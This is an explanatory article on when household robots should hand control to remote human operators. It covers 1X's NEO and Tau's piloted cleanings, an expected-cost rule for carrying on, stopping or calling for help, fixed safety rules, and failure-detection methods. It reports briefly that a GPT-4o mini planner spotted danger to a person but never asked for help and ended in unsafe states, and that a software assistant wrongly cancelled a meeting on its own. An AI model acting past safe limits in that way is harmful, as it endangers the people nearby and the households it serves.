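# When a home robot should hand control to a remote human

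## Home robots and the people who operate them from a distance

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have been common for years, but household robots with arms and hands are only now reaching homes. They are built for chores such as folding laundry, clearing tables and unloading dishwashers, though they cannot yet finish most chores unaided. Their makers therefore employ remote operators, who can see through the robot's cameras and advise or steer it over a network. In a handoff, the robot's software passes control, or a single decision, to one of these operators.

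### The stages of a handoff

Suppose a robot is unloading a dishwasher while nobody is home. It puts the plates and bowls in a cupboard, then reaches for a fork whose tines are caught in the mesh of the cutlery basket. When the robot pulls the fork, the whole basket rises with it. The robot lets go and tries again, but the same thing happens.

The software first has to detect that something is wrong, which is fairly easy here because the fork is still in the basket after two attempts. A measured condition that makes the robot request a handoff is called a trigger, and a designer might set this one at two failed grasps. The robot then sends its request, preferably with a picture of the basket and a note of what it was trying to do, so that the person who answers does not have to work that out.

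Until a remote operator answers, the robot has to wait in a safe state, meaning a posture and place in which it can't hurt anyone or break anything. A robot that freezes with a knife half out of the basket and one arm across the open door is not in a safe state. Cutting the power may be worse, because a two-legged robot falls over without power. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that rents out cleaning robots, has a "safety mode" in which the robot lies down on the floor, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. That deals with the risk of falling, but a robot holding a glass would have to put it down first.

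When an operator becomes available, she takes over, and the arms follow her commands instead of the software's. She uses one arm to hold the basket down and the other to work the fork loose, then returns control to the software. If she has left the basket on the counter, the software's plan for the next fork is out of date, so the robot must look at the scene again before it moves.

Things can go wrong at any of these points, but two errors are very common. One is a missed handoff, where the robot should have called a person but carried on and failed, for example by pulling until the basket broke. The other is an unnecessary handoff, where the robot calls about a fork it would have freed on the third try.

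### How much the operator does

The lightest form of remote involvement is advice. The robot sends a picture and a question, such as which cupboard the bowls belong in, and the operator answers. The robot's policy, the learned program that turns what it senses into movements, still controls all the movement. In a more involved form, the robot proposes a plan, such as holding the basket with the left hand and pulling with the right, and waits for the operator to approve it. Both are remote assistance, because the robot controls its own movements. Robotaxi companies make a similar distinction between advising a car and driving it.

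Under shared control, the operator and the software both contribute to a movement. The operator might steer the hand towards a fork while the software limits the grip force. In full teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements directly, often with a virtual-reality headset. The two overlap in practice, since the software on a legged robot usually keeps it balanced even while the operator steers the hands.

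The difference between advising a robot and controlling its movements matters for the network as well as for the person, because control tolerates less delay. Advice about a cupboard can arrive ten seconds late without doing harm, but a command to loosen the grip on a wine glass could arrive too late to keep the glass from breaking.

Handoffs also differ in how they begin. In a planned session, the owner books an operator for a chore the robot has not learned, so someone is available and the household knows when to expect them. A handoff that the robot starts itself comes unannounced in the middle of a task, and works only if the robot detects that it is in trouble and an operator is free to answer. In an arrangement between these two, an operator watches the robot all the time and steps in when she judges it necessary. The robot then doesn't need to request help, but the company has to pay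 her even when nothing is wrong.

### NEO and its scheduled experts

1X, a company in Palo Alto, California, opened orders for a humanoid called NEO in October 2025. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) gave the price as $20,000 for priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that would ship later. They promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a remote operator, whom the company calls a "1X Expert", to guide it through the work. This is a planned session in the sense above.

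It is unclear how much of the housework remote operators will do. 1X's website shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, but the technology news site OODA Loop noted in 2026 that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For complicated jobs such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee in a headset takes control of the robot's body and cameras.

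1X booked 10,000 orders for NEO in five days. In the company's *NEO Factory* (2026), published at the end of April, chief executive Bernt Børnich told buyers that some would get their robots that year and others later. Most of the robots being made at the time went to 1X staff for testing in their homes. On 3 November, the technology journalist Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the promise of deliveries before the end of the year. The public evidence about NEO's remote sessions therefore consists of 1X's announcements and demonstrations for journalists, which is weak support for any view of how the sessions will work in customers' homes.

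### Tau's piloted cleanings

Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for visits from its humanoid robots instead of selling them. The service launched in San Francisco in the summer of 2026 as an invitation-only pilot open to 1,000 households. The robots vacuum, clean counters and take out the rubbish while technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the AI that controls them and can step in if a robot gets stuck. Co-founder and chief executive Alexander Koch told CBS News that the robot did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly directed this.

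The service thus mixes several levels of human involvement in one visit. Telling a robot which patch of floor to vacuum can be just advice. The robot makes beds and folds laundry under full teleoperation, copying a pilot's movements as sensors track them. This description of bed-making and laundry comes from an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

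The magazine's reporter signed up without at first identifying as a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which she said had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. Tau waived the charge and offered another cleaning. The second visit went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

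Two visits are only anecdotal evidence, but the first failure matters because, by Weinzierl's account, the fault was at the operator's end. A robot that depends on its pilot to get up the stairs has nobody to hand over to when the pilot's equipment overheats, so it needs a way to stop safely without the pilot. The dripping taps are a smaller problem, and perhaps unsurprising when a person has to work through a claw hand and a pair of cameras.

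Tau now charges $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit. By November it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Koch wants to reach 1,000 a week by 2027 and to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Weinzierl told the magazine that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, which seems to conflict with what Koch had said in the summer. The robot may have improved since then, or the two founders may have meant different things, since a robot can push a vacuum cleaner by itself and still need someone to choose the room. Readers can't learn much from a claim that a robot does a chore "autonomously" unless the company also says who made the decisions.

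Neither 1X nor Tau has described a service that relies on the robot to detect a problem and request help. Owners of 1X robots book an expert, and Tau's technicians are already watching. Robots that request help themselves are easier to find in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan picking arm, for instance, requests a human when it cannot handle an item.

### What household robots can do unaided

The example of Vulcan comes from Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI. They rated robots on concrete tasks, using a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment", and excluded demonstrations that depended on human control. None of their six household tasks had reached the fourth step, "pilot deployment", by February 2026.

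| Task | Rating | Strongest evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use beyond towels and napkins |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Clothes into baskets and beds made, in homes absent from the training data | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot loaded and unloaded a dishwasher and started the wash | Small cutlery; a whole kitchen from start to finish |
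| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | One robot carried a bag out of a building by lift | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | One robot watered plants in at most twice a person's time | Accuracy: it spilled water and poured some on leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A sandwich, an omelette, grilled meat | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |

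"Validated in lab" means that robots have shown most of the required abilities under controlled conditions with reasonable reliability. "Significant limits in lab" is a weaker rating, meaning that robots have shown separate skills under severe constraints. Dishwasher tasks fall in the second group. The most complete demonstration, by the company Figure, covered plates, bowls and glasses but no forks or knives, and nobody had tested how such robots handle a nearly full machine compared with a nearly empty one. They should be expected to fail when a fork is stuck in a basket.

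Even at the better success rates, an operator has plenty of work. At 95% success per garment, a robot folding a basket of twenty T-shirts fails once on average, so if it called an operator after every failure, the owner would see about one handoff per wash. Not every failure needs a handoff. In a 24-hour run by DYNA Robotics, a robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. That implies about five bad folds that nobody corrected, but a badly folded napkin is harmless. By contrast, Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, reported that many unusual cases needed teleoperation.

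Later evidence is mixed. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited the 88% figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The gap between that figure and the laundry results shows how much a success rate depends on the tasks tested. In June, the Chinese company GigaAI had 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots in household testing, according to *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. One of them served a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes and loaded dishes into a dishwasher, but it did this in a model apartment, which is easier for a robot than a lived-in home.

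Forecasts also deserve some caution. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS that effective home cleaning was another decade away. But the designer of a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. The company Physical Intelligence met many of his challenges within months. According to Rivière and Denain, its average reliability on them was around 52%. A robot that fails about half the time in a kitchen needs a person on call, even though one success is enough to make a video.

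### Why a company may want more handoffs

Robots learn many of these skills through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. An operator who frees a fork in a customer's dishwasher may therefore also be producing training data. Both companies are open about this. Jang and colleagues advertised the expert sessions as a way of "helping NEO learn while getting the job done", and Tau trains its AI on data from its cleanings, including video from inside customers' homes, which clearly affects customers' privacy.

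Sessions in real homes are especially useful for this purpose. Rivière and Denain concluded that household robots are limited mainly by how well they cope with new places and objects, and the bedroom-tidying model they assessed had learned from only about 104 homes. A recording of the policy failing in an unfamiliar kitchen fills a gap in the training data that another hour in the laboratory might not. Partly for this reason, the trade journalist Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, urged 1X to embrace teleoperation, calling it "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline".

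Tau's prices also suggest that the recordings are part of what it gets in return for its visits. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS. At $30 per robot per visit, recovering that sum would take almost 1,700 visits, even without counting pilots' pay, and the whole company has made only a couple of hundred. But startups often sell below cost to win customers, so the low price doesn't prove Tau's motive.

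This creates a conflict of interest. If a company cared only about safety and a finished chore, it would call an operator when her help was worth the cost and the intrusion. A company that also wants the recording has a reason to have the robot call more often, even about forks it could have freed itself. It may also keep the operator on to finish the cutlery after the fork is out.

Other pressures favour fewer handovers. Operators cost money, frequent calls make the robot look less capable, and companies may come to need fewer demonstrations. In January, 1X (2026) announced a "world model" that draws on internet video, is fine-tuned with robot data, and is meant to let NEO attempt tasks it has never practised. According to humanoid.guide, a website about humanoid robots, 1X presents this as a move away from heavy reliance on teleoperation data. 1X still offers expert sessions that teach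 the robot, so its need for demonstrations has presumably shrunk but not disappeared.

The argument rests on incentives and does not show that 1X or Tau acts on them. A company could remove much of the suspicion by collecting its demonstrations in planned sessions that the owner has agreed to, and by having the robot call for help only when it has real difficulty. If the robot then called often about a simple task, such as picking up a fork, the owner would know that something was wrong with the robot or with the triggers for its calls.

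## Carry on, stop or hand over: the decision rule

Whether a robot calls for help too often depends on how much trouble the calls cause and how much they prevent. Suppose the robot at the dishwasher has reached a wet bowl and its grip may not hold. It can carry on, hand over to a remote operator, or stop and leave the bowl in the rack. Its designers can have it pick the option with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

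### When a call is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it carries on, and q the probability that the operator fails if she takes over. L is the loss from a failure, such as the price of the bowl. k is the loss from the call itself, which covers the operator's time, the wait and the intrusion of a stranger looking into the kitchen.

Carrying on costs pL on average. Handing over costs qL + k, since the operator may drop the bowl too, and the call costs the same whether she does or not. Handing over is therefore cheaper when pL > qL + k. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

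p > q + k/L

The right-hand side is the threshold above which the robot should call. Suppose the operator fails 3% of the time and a call costs $1.20. For a $40 bowl, k/L is also 3%, so the threshold is 6%. The robot should carry on if it has a 5% chance of dropping the bowl and call if it has a 10% chance.

If failure would cause an injury costing $20,000, k/L is close to zero and the threshold is about 3%. The decision then depends mainly on whether the operator is less likely to fail than the robot, and the price of the call matters little. Cutting the operator's failure rate from 3% to 2% would save $200 per call on average, compared with 60 cents from halving the price of the call.

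At the other extreme, the annoyance of a badly folded napkin might cost the owner the equivalent of 50 cents. The threshold is then 243%, which no probability can reach. On these figures, the robot should never call a human about a failure that would cost less than about $1.24, however likely that failure is.

A company that wants recordings for training has a lower k than the household. If a recording is worth $1 to the company, the company's k is 20 cents, and its threshold for the bowl falls from 6% to 3.5%.

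### When stopping is cheaper than either

Stopping also has a cost, s, which includes the unfinished chore and the risk involved in reaching a safe state. Stopping is the best choice when s is below both pL and qL + k. The table assumes a robot with a 5% chance of failure, the same operator as before, and a safe stop that costs $5.

| Possible failure | Loss | Carry on | Hand over | Stop | Cheapest |
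|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly folded napkin | $0.50 | $0.03 | $1.22 | $5.00 | Carry on |
| Broken bowl | $40 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $5.00 | Carry on |
| Broken casserole dish | $100 | $5.00 | $4.20 | $5.00 | Hand over |
| Injury | $20,000 | $1,000 | $601 | $5.00 | Stop |

With these numbers, calling the operator is the cheapest choice only for losses between $60 and about $127. Below that range, the call costs more than it saves, and above it, the operator's 3% risk is worse than an unfinished chore. Other figures would move the range, but when someone could get hurt, stopping is usually better than calling if the robot can do it safely and at little cost. The robot can still call after the child has left the kitchen.

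A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has no such stop. If it freezes, it is left holding the pan in the air, and the oil could spill if a child knocks the pan or the battery runs out. To put the pan down, the robot needs a clear, heatproof surface and a movement much like the one it was likely to get wrong. If that movement has a 4% chance of causing the $20,000 injury, stopping costs $805, and handing over is the best option at $601. But the robot has to hold the pan while it waits for the operator. If the wait adds two percentage points to the risk of injury, handing over costs about $1,001 and becomes the worst of the three options.

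The robot should therefore do this calculation before it lifts the pan, while stopping still costs $5. The same applies to mistakes that do no damage until later. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can look competent at every step while risk builds up unseen. If a robot mistakes a wool jumper for cotton and puts it in the washing machine, anyone can still take it out. The harm comes when the robot starts a hot wash, so it should check just before it presses the button.

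### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Researchers first worked out most of this decision rule for classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, while a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. It should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier should answer if it is more than 80% sure.

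Chow's rule is the special case of the robot's rule in which L is 1, k is c and q is zero. A robot that followed it would assume that the operator never makes mistakes and that every call carries the same penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general version in which the penalty varies from case to case. A home robot needs that version, because the penalty for a call is higher when the operators are busy or somebody in the home is not fully dressed.

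Research on "learning to defer", in which programs learn when to leave a decision to an expert, takes into account that the expert, here the operator, can be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right about the case. They also allowed for a cost of asking, which gives p > q + k/L with L set to 1. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the cost of deferring is a weight times the expert's error, plus a constant, which has the same form as qL + k.

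Mozannar and Sontag also argued against training a program first and deciding afterwards when it should defer. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, while a simple program trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. If the program instead learns when to defer during training, it leaves the larger group to the expert and becomes good at the other. For a robot company, this means finding out what its operators are good at before choosing which skills to train the robot in. If the operators free trapped forks reliably but often drop wet glasses because they can't feel them slipping, training the robot to handle glasses would help more than training it to free forks.

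A recent extension, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), covers both which expert to ask and what information to obtain for that expert. In a home, that information might be a second camera angle. Suppose moving the camera costs 20 cents and cuts the operator's failure rate from 3% to 2%. For a $40 bowl, this reduces the expected loss by 40 cents, so it is worth doing. For the napkin, it reduces the expected loss by only half a cent, so it is not.

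These results apply only partly to robots. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays. A radiologist can read an X-ray later, but a robot may be in the middle of a physical task, such as moving a bowl, when it defers.

### When nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) dealt with the problem of an expert who doesn't answer. They had built software assistants, called Fridays, for a research group at the University of Southern California. If a user seemed likely to miss a meeting, his Friday could ask him what to tell the others or decide for itself.

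In the first version, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the program acted on its own. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

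The researchers replaced the single decision to ask or act with what they called a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which the agent may ask a person, wait for a set time, gain more time or take the decision back. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to answer and the agent then acts. They valued a strategy by taking the quality of the decision at each moment when an answer might come, subtracting a penalty for the wait, and weighting the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. They also counted the value of the fallback in case no answer came.

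For a robot, a simpler version is enough. Let a be the probability that an operator answers in time, w the cost of waiting until the limit, and f the cost of the fallback. Asking then costs

a(qL + k) + (1 − a)(w + f)

In the example of the $100 casserole dish from the table, the robot asks for help, waits up to a minute at a cost of 50 cents, and stops if nobody has answered. If operators answer 80% of such calls in time, asking costs $4.46 on average, compared with $5 for stopping at once. If they answer fewer than about 38%, the robot should stop without asking.

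The choice of fallback matters more than the exact time limit. H(5)A is a poor strategy for a robot that called because its grip was failing, since the grip will be no better after five minutes without an answer. Such a robot should usually fall back on stopping. Better still, it should give itself more time before it calls, as the assistants did by postponing meetings. For example, a robot that first puts the dish on the counter can wait an hour for a reply.

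Scerri and colleagues also reviewed simpler rules, such as handing over whenever uncertainty is high or whenever a mistake could do serious harm. A household robot following the first rule would call about trivial matters such as napkins, and one following the second would call every time it carried a glass of water past a laptop. The expected-cost rule avoids both problems, but users of the assistants still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of the result of the calculation.

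### Rules that apply at any level of confidence

Household robots need such guarantees even more, because the calculation becomes less reliable as the potential loss grows. With $20,000 at risk, an error of one percentage point in p changes the expected cost of carrying on by $200. A slightly overconfident robot would therefore carry on when it should stop or hand over.

A planner can also recognise a danger and fail to act on it. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI planners on 23 simulated tasks, including one in which a robot had to cut something near a person. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs, but it never asked for help, and every run ended in an unsafe state. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may well do better. But a fixed rule against cutting with a person in reach would have required the model only to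 recognise the danger, which it did every time.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish tasks that a robot can make safe, such as watering a plant after moving a power strip out of the way, from requests that it should refuse, such as cutting a battery with a knife. An operator can help with the power strip, but the robot should not call one to cut the battery, because nobody should do that, however skilled they are.

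An operator generally has better judgement than the robot but has to use its arms and cameras. She is useful when the robot may misunderstand what it sees, but much less useful when the danger comes from the robot's body or the network connection, or when the decision belongs to the household. Fixed rules for a home could follow from these distinctions.

| Condition | Who may act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
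| Person or pet within reach of the arms | Nobody, until they have moved away | The operator has a limited view and her commands arrive late |
| Hot pans, boiling water, irons | Nobody, unless the maker has approved the robot for heat; an operator may put down what the robot already holds | Freezing can be as dangerous as moving |
| Blades | An operator, if the maker has approved the robot for blades and nobody is in reach; otherwise nobody | Judgement helps, but a poor grip remains a poor grip |
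| Loads above the rated limit | Nobody | An operator can't make the arms stronger |
| Medicines | Nobody using the robot; a resident or carer handles them | A camera view is a poor way to check a prescription, and the mistake may come to light too late |
| Irreversible acts, such as throwing out papers | The robot or an operator, after the resident has agreed | The operator doesn't know what the household wants to keep |
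| A resident says "stop" | Nobody, until the resident restarts the robot | A stop that an operator can cancel offers little protection |

The rules can conflict. If a resident shouts "stop" while the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, the robot should make only the movements it needs to put the pan down safely. It should do the same if a child runs up to it, preferably moving away from the child.

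Strict rules also have drawbacks. A cat on the worktop could delay the washing-up all afternoon, which is only a nuisance, but a resident who can't reach her pills may miss a dose if the robot won't touch them. A carer who knows the prescription would have to make other arrangements for the pills in advance, because neither the robot's confidence nor an operator's good intentions can replace that knowledge.

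### The limits set by 1X and ISO

Some of these rules already exist as product limits. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that, according to Bernt Børnich of 1X, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. NEO still relied on remote operators at the time, so the limits presumably cover their work too. The limits should also apply to owners, since 1X lets them steer the robot with a VR headset.

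The company's written limits are less clear. The specifications on 1X's product page, *NEO*, list an arm payload of 18 pounds, a carrying limit of 55 pounds and a lifting limit of 154 pounds, but nothing about heat or blades. A 20-pound pot of soup is within the carrying limit but above the arm payload, so an operator would need to know which figure applies.

Børnich's limits are also hard to reconcile with some of the advertised chores. NEO is supposed to unload dishwashers, which often contain sharp knives that someone else will have to put away. It is also supposed to open the door to guests, but a robot can't easily undo letting in a burglar. Jang and colleagues promised that NEO could work while the owner relaxes nearby, so a rule about people within reach would apply quite often.

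The main international standard for such robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, from 2014, was still current in June 2026, when ISO listed the second edition as a final draft. An earlier draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on extreme temperatures, collisions, instability while carrying loads, stopping, restarting and "autonomous decisions and actions". It also covers autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, which matter when control passes between software and a person.

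The draft bases the required performance of safety controls on the severity of harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. Severity and probability correspond roughly to L and p, but the manufacturer assesses them when it designs the robot, so the robot doesn't have to estimate them during a chore. This suits fixed rules well. However, the draft excludes medical robots and primarily covers human safety, so a manufacturer could presumably comply with it and still sell a robot that breaks bowls and throws away tax returns.

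### Can anyone measure L and q in a home?

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. A robot can't tell a $5 bowl from an heirloom, and no operator's failure rate is known for every kitchen. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises a similar objection to Chow's rule, which requires exact probabilities that are "impossible in practice".

This is a smaller problem for L than it seems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the classifier's confidence falls, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision if both are on the same side. The robot's threshold also depends only weakly on L. It is 7% for a $30 bowl, 5% for a $60 bowl, and between 3% and 3.3% for anything worth more than $400. Rough categories would therefore be enough for most objects,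 and the owner can point out the heirlooms.

The operator's failure rate, q, is harder to estimate, and any error in it shifts the threshold by the same amount. A company can use its records, but failures are rare. Three failures in 100 handoffs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 failures in 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4.3%. The records also come from cases difficult enough for the robot to call the operator, so they are a poor guide to how the operator would do on easy ones.

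Experiments suggest that a robot can estimate the value of a call in seconds, without putting a price on every object. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared a robot's chance of success straight after a failure with its chance after a person had reset the scene. The paper's rule values each success at 50 seconds of robot time, and the robot would ask for help only if the improvement was worth more than the 8.8 seconds of human time that a reset took. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time, help must raise the chance of success by about 18 percentage points. If it counts three times as much, the figure is about 53 points.

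This is the same rule in other units, with 50 seconds as L and the weighted 8.8 seconds as k. It was tested on past attempts and did not control the robot. A reset is simpler than freeing a fork in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a home would need a larger k.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a robot learned when to ask from records of how much past interventions had helped and how well it had progressed alone. It made fewer unnecessary requests and gave novices more support without holding back experts. This suggests a company should estimate q separately for different operators. But the robot's job was exploration, where a bad decision about calling mostly wastes time. A household robot would also need records of breakages. Kim and colleagues still list "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the field's gaps.

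The objection is strongest for serious injuries. They should be so rare that no company will have enough of them to estimate q, and few people would accept a dollar figure for a scalded child. The fixed rules on people, heat and blades exist for these cases and don't depend on either number. The expected-cost rule is better suited to crockery and laundry, where mistakes are minor and happen often enough for a company to count them and learn from them.

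Intrusion may be the hardest harm to quantify, but the household can limit the number of calls instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of cases it declines to classify below a set level. An owner could similarly allow two calls a day, which the robot would save for cases where an operator is likely to prevent the largest loss. The limit should not apply when the robot is already holding something dangerous, such as a hot pan.

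## How a robot detects that it may fail

The decision rule depends on p, the probability that the robot will fail. The robot can't measure p directly, so it relies on signals that tend to rise before or during a failure, such as disagreement between policies or time spent without progress. A designer chooses the threshold at which each signal triggers a handoff. No known signal catches every kind of failure, so these thresholds affect both how often the robot calls a human and which mistakes it makes alone.

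### Disagreement among policies

Several policies that have learned the same task should propose similar movements, so a robot can treat disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trained ten neural networks to imitate the same expert. At each step it computed the variance of the networks' proposals, which it called "doubt", and let the expert act if the variance was above a limit.

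Suppose five networks output hand movements of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres towards a fork. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.004. If they output −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5 centimetres, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 5.2, so the robot should not act on the average.

The networks disagree more where demonstrations were sparse, because training did not push them towards the same answer there. Menda and colleagues used this disagreement as a stand-in for danger, assuming that experts keep away from states close to failure. That assumption makes sense for a vehicle near a wall but is weaker in a kitchen, where a new tablecloth is unfamiliar but harmless, and people leave glasses near the edge of the worktop every day.

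The method's second check measures how far the learner's movement is from the expert's. A home robot can't use this check because nobody is supplying the right movement at every step. In simulated tests, the check on doubt alone produced a better policy than the second check alone, so going without the second check may make little difference.

Measuring doubt by how much the networks disagree causes unnecessary handoffs when there are several good ways to do something. Half the networks might propose picking up a mug by the handle and the other half by the rim. Either grip would work, but the variance is large. Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly does things one way, which rules this problem out in theory. Missed handoffs are harder to prevent. If no demonstration included a wet glass, all ten networks may propose gripping it as if it were dry, so the variance stays small.

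### Entropy of the output tokens

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Some of these models write a movement as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model writes text. For each token, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability. The entropy of these probabilities measures how widely they are spread:

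H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 3.3 bits if ten tokens each have a probability of 10%, but about 0.2 bits if one token has 97% and another has 3%. A simple trigger fires when the average entropy over the tokens of a movement exceeds a limit. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) also includes a running average of token probabilities, which reduces the effect of a single odd step.

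Entropy takes almost no computation, but according to *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), such measures mainly capture how decisive the model is, not noise in its surroundings. Entropy can therefore be low even when the model has misjudged an object, such as a fork.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested entropy as a trigger on a robot arm that lifted vegetables and put a pot in the sink in a toy kitchen. The researchers marked every step at which the robot needed help. A fixed limit on entropy caught 82% of those steps, but only 32% of the steps it flagged needed help. They then trained a small network on the sequence of uncertainty values for each token. It caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of the steps it flagged were correct, so the order of the values carries information that an average loses.

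Marking every step takes an expert a lot of time, so another version of the network was trained only on whether each run had succeeded. It was right about 85% of the steps it flagged but caught just 19% of those that needed help. In a real-time comparison, it also requested help later in failed runs, at about the eighth step, while the version trained on marked steps did so between the fifth and sixth. However, the version trained on marked steps made more unnecessary requests, with 0.7 per successful run against 0.1. At that rate, a household whose robot did ten chores a day without failing would get about seven unnecessary calls a day.

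### Unfamiliar input and risky moments

Failures are so varied that a company can't collect examples of them all. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a robot failed to put a square on a peg in several ways. The square slipped out early or late, landed at an angle, or never left the table. The paper's detector, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs and flags anything unlike them.

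Their best failure score comes from a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. The network maps unfamiliar observations further from zero, and the score is the squared distance. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold, which changes during the task because a hand reaching for a towel normally looks different from one folding it.

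A trigger based on novelty alone would cause many unnecessary handoffs, because a robot can succeed in unfamiliar circumstances and a home contains hundreds of objects in colours it has never seen. Xu and colleagues started one test with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, neither of which was in the training data. In another, the robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. It usually failed to fold the crumpled towel, but it could succeed in both tests.

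Measuring novelty also fails to catch familiar moments that require precision. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) give the examples of bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. A robot may have done these tasks many times and still fail often. They therefore also measure risk. A second network estimates the probability, discounted for time, that the robot will reach its goal from its current position, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The robot calls for help if either risk or novelty, measured by disagreement among networks, is too high.

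In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with both signals, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 after training with either one alone. When it could also call for help during the test, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Ten volunteers then supervised three simulated robots, playing a memory game and stepping in when a robot called. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, with 7.9 interventions. When the volunteers had no game but had to watch the robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions. Letting robots call for help can therefore work better than relying on a person to notice problems, at least when that person supervises three robots.

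The thresholds come from a budget for how often people are willing to intervene. If the budget is 1% of steps, each threshold is the level that 1% of previously visited states exceeded. This budget is easy to set but has little to do with the cost rule. The robot would call for help at its riskiest 1% of moments even if all of them were safe, and if half its moments were dangerous, it would not call at many of them. The risk estimate is also trustworthy only near states in the training data, so Hoque and colleagues rely on novelty everywhere else.

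### The policy's internal features

A policy's intermediate results may reveal more than its output about whether a task is going well. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) feeds the values in the policy's last layer, just before they become a movement, into a small network trained on successful and failed runs. The idea is that failures in different tasks produce similar values inside the policy. In one simulated run, the values moved into a "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

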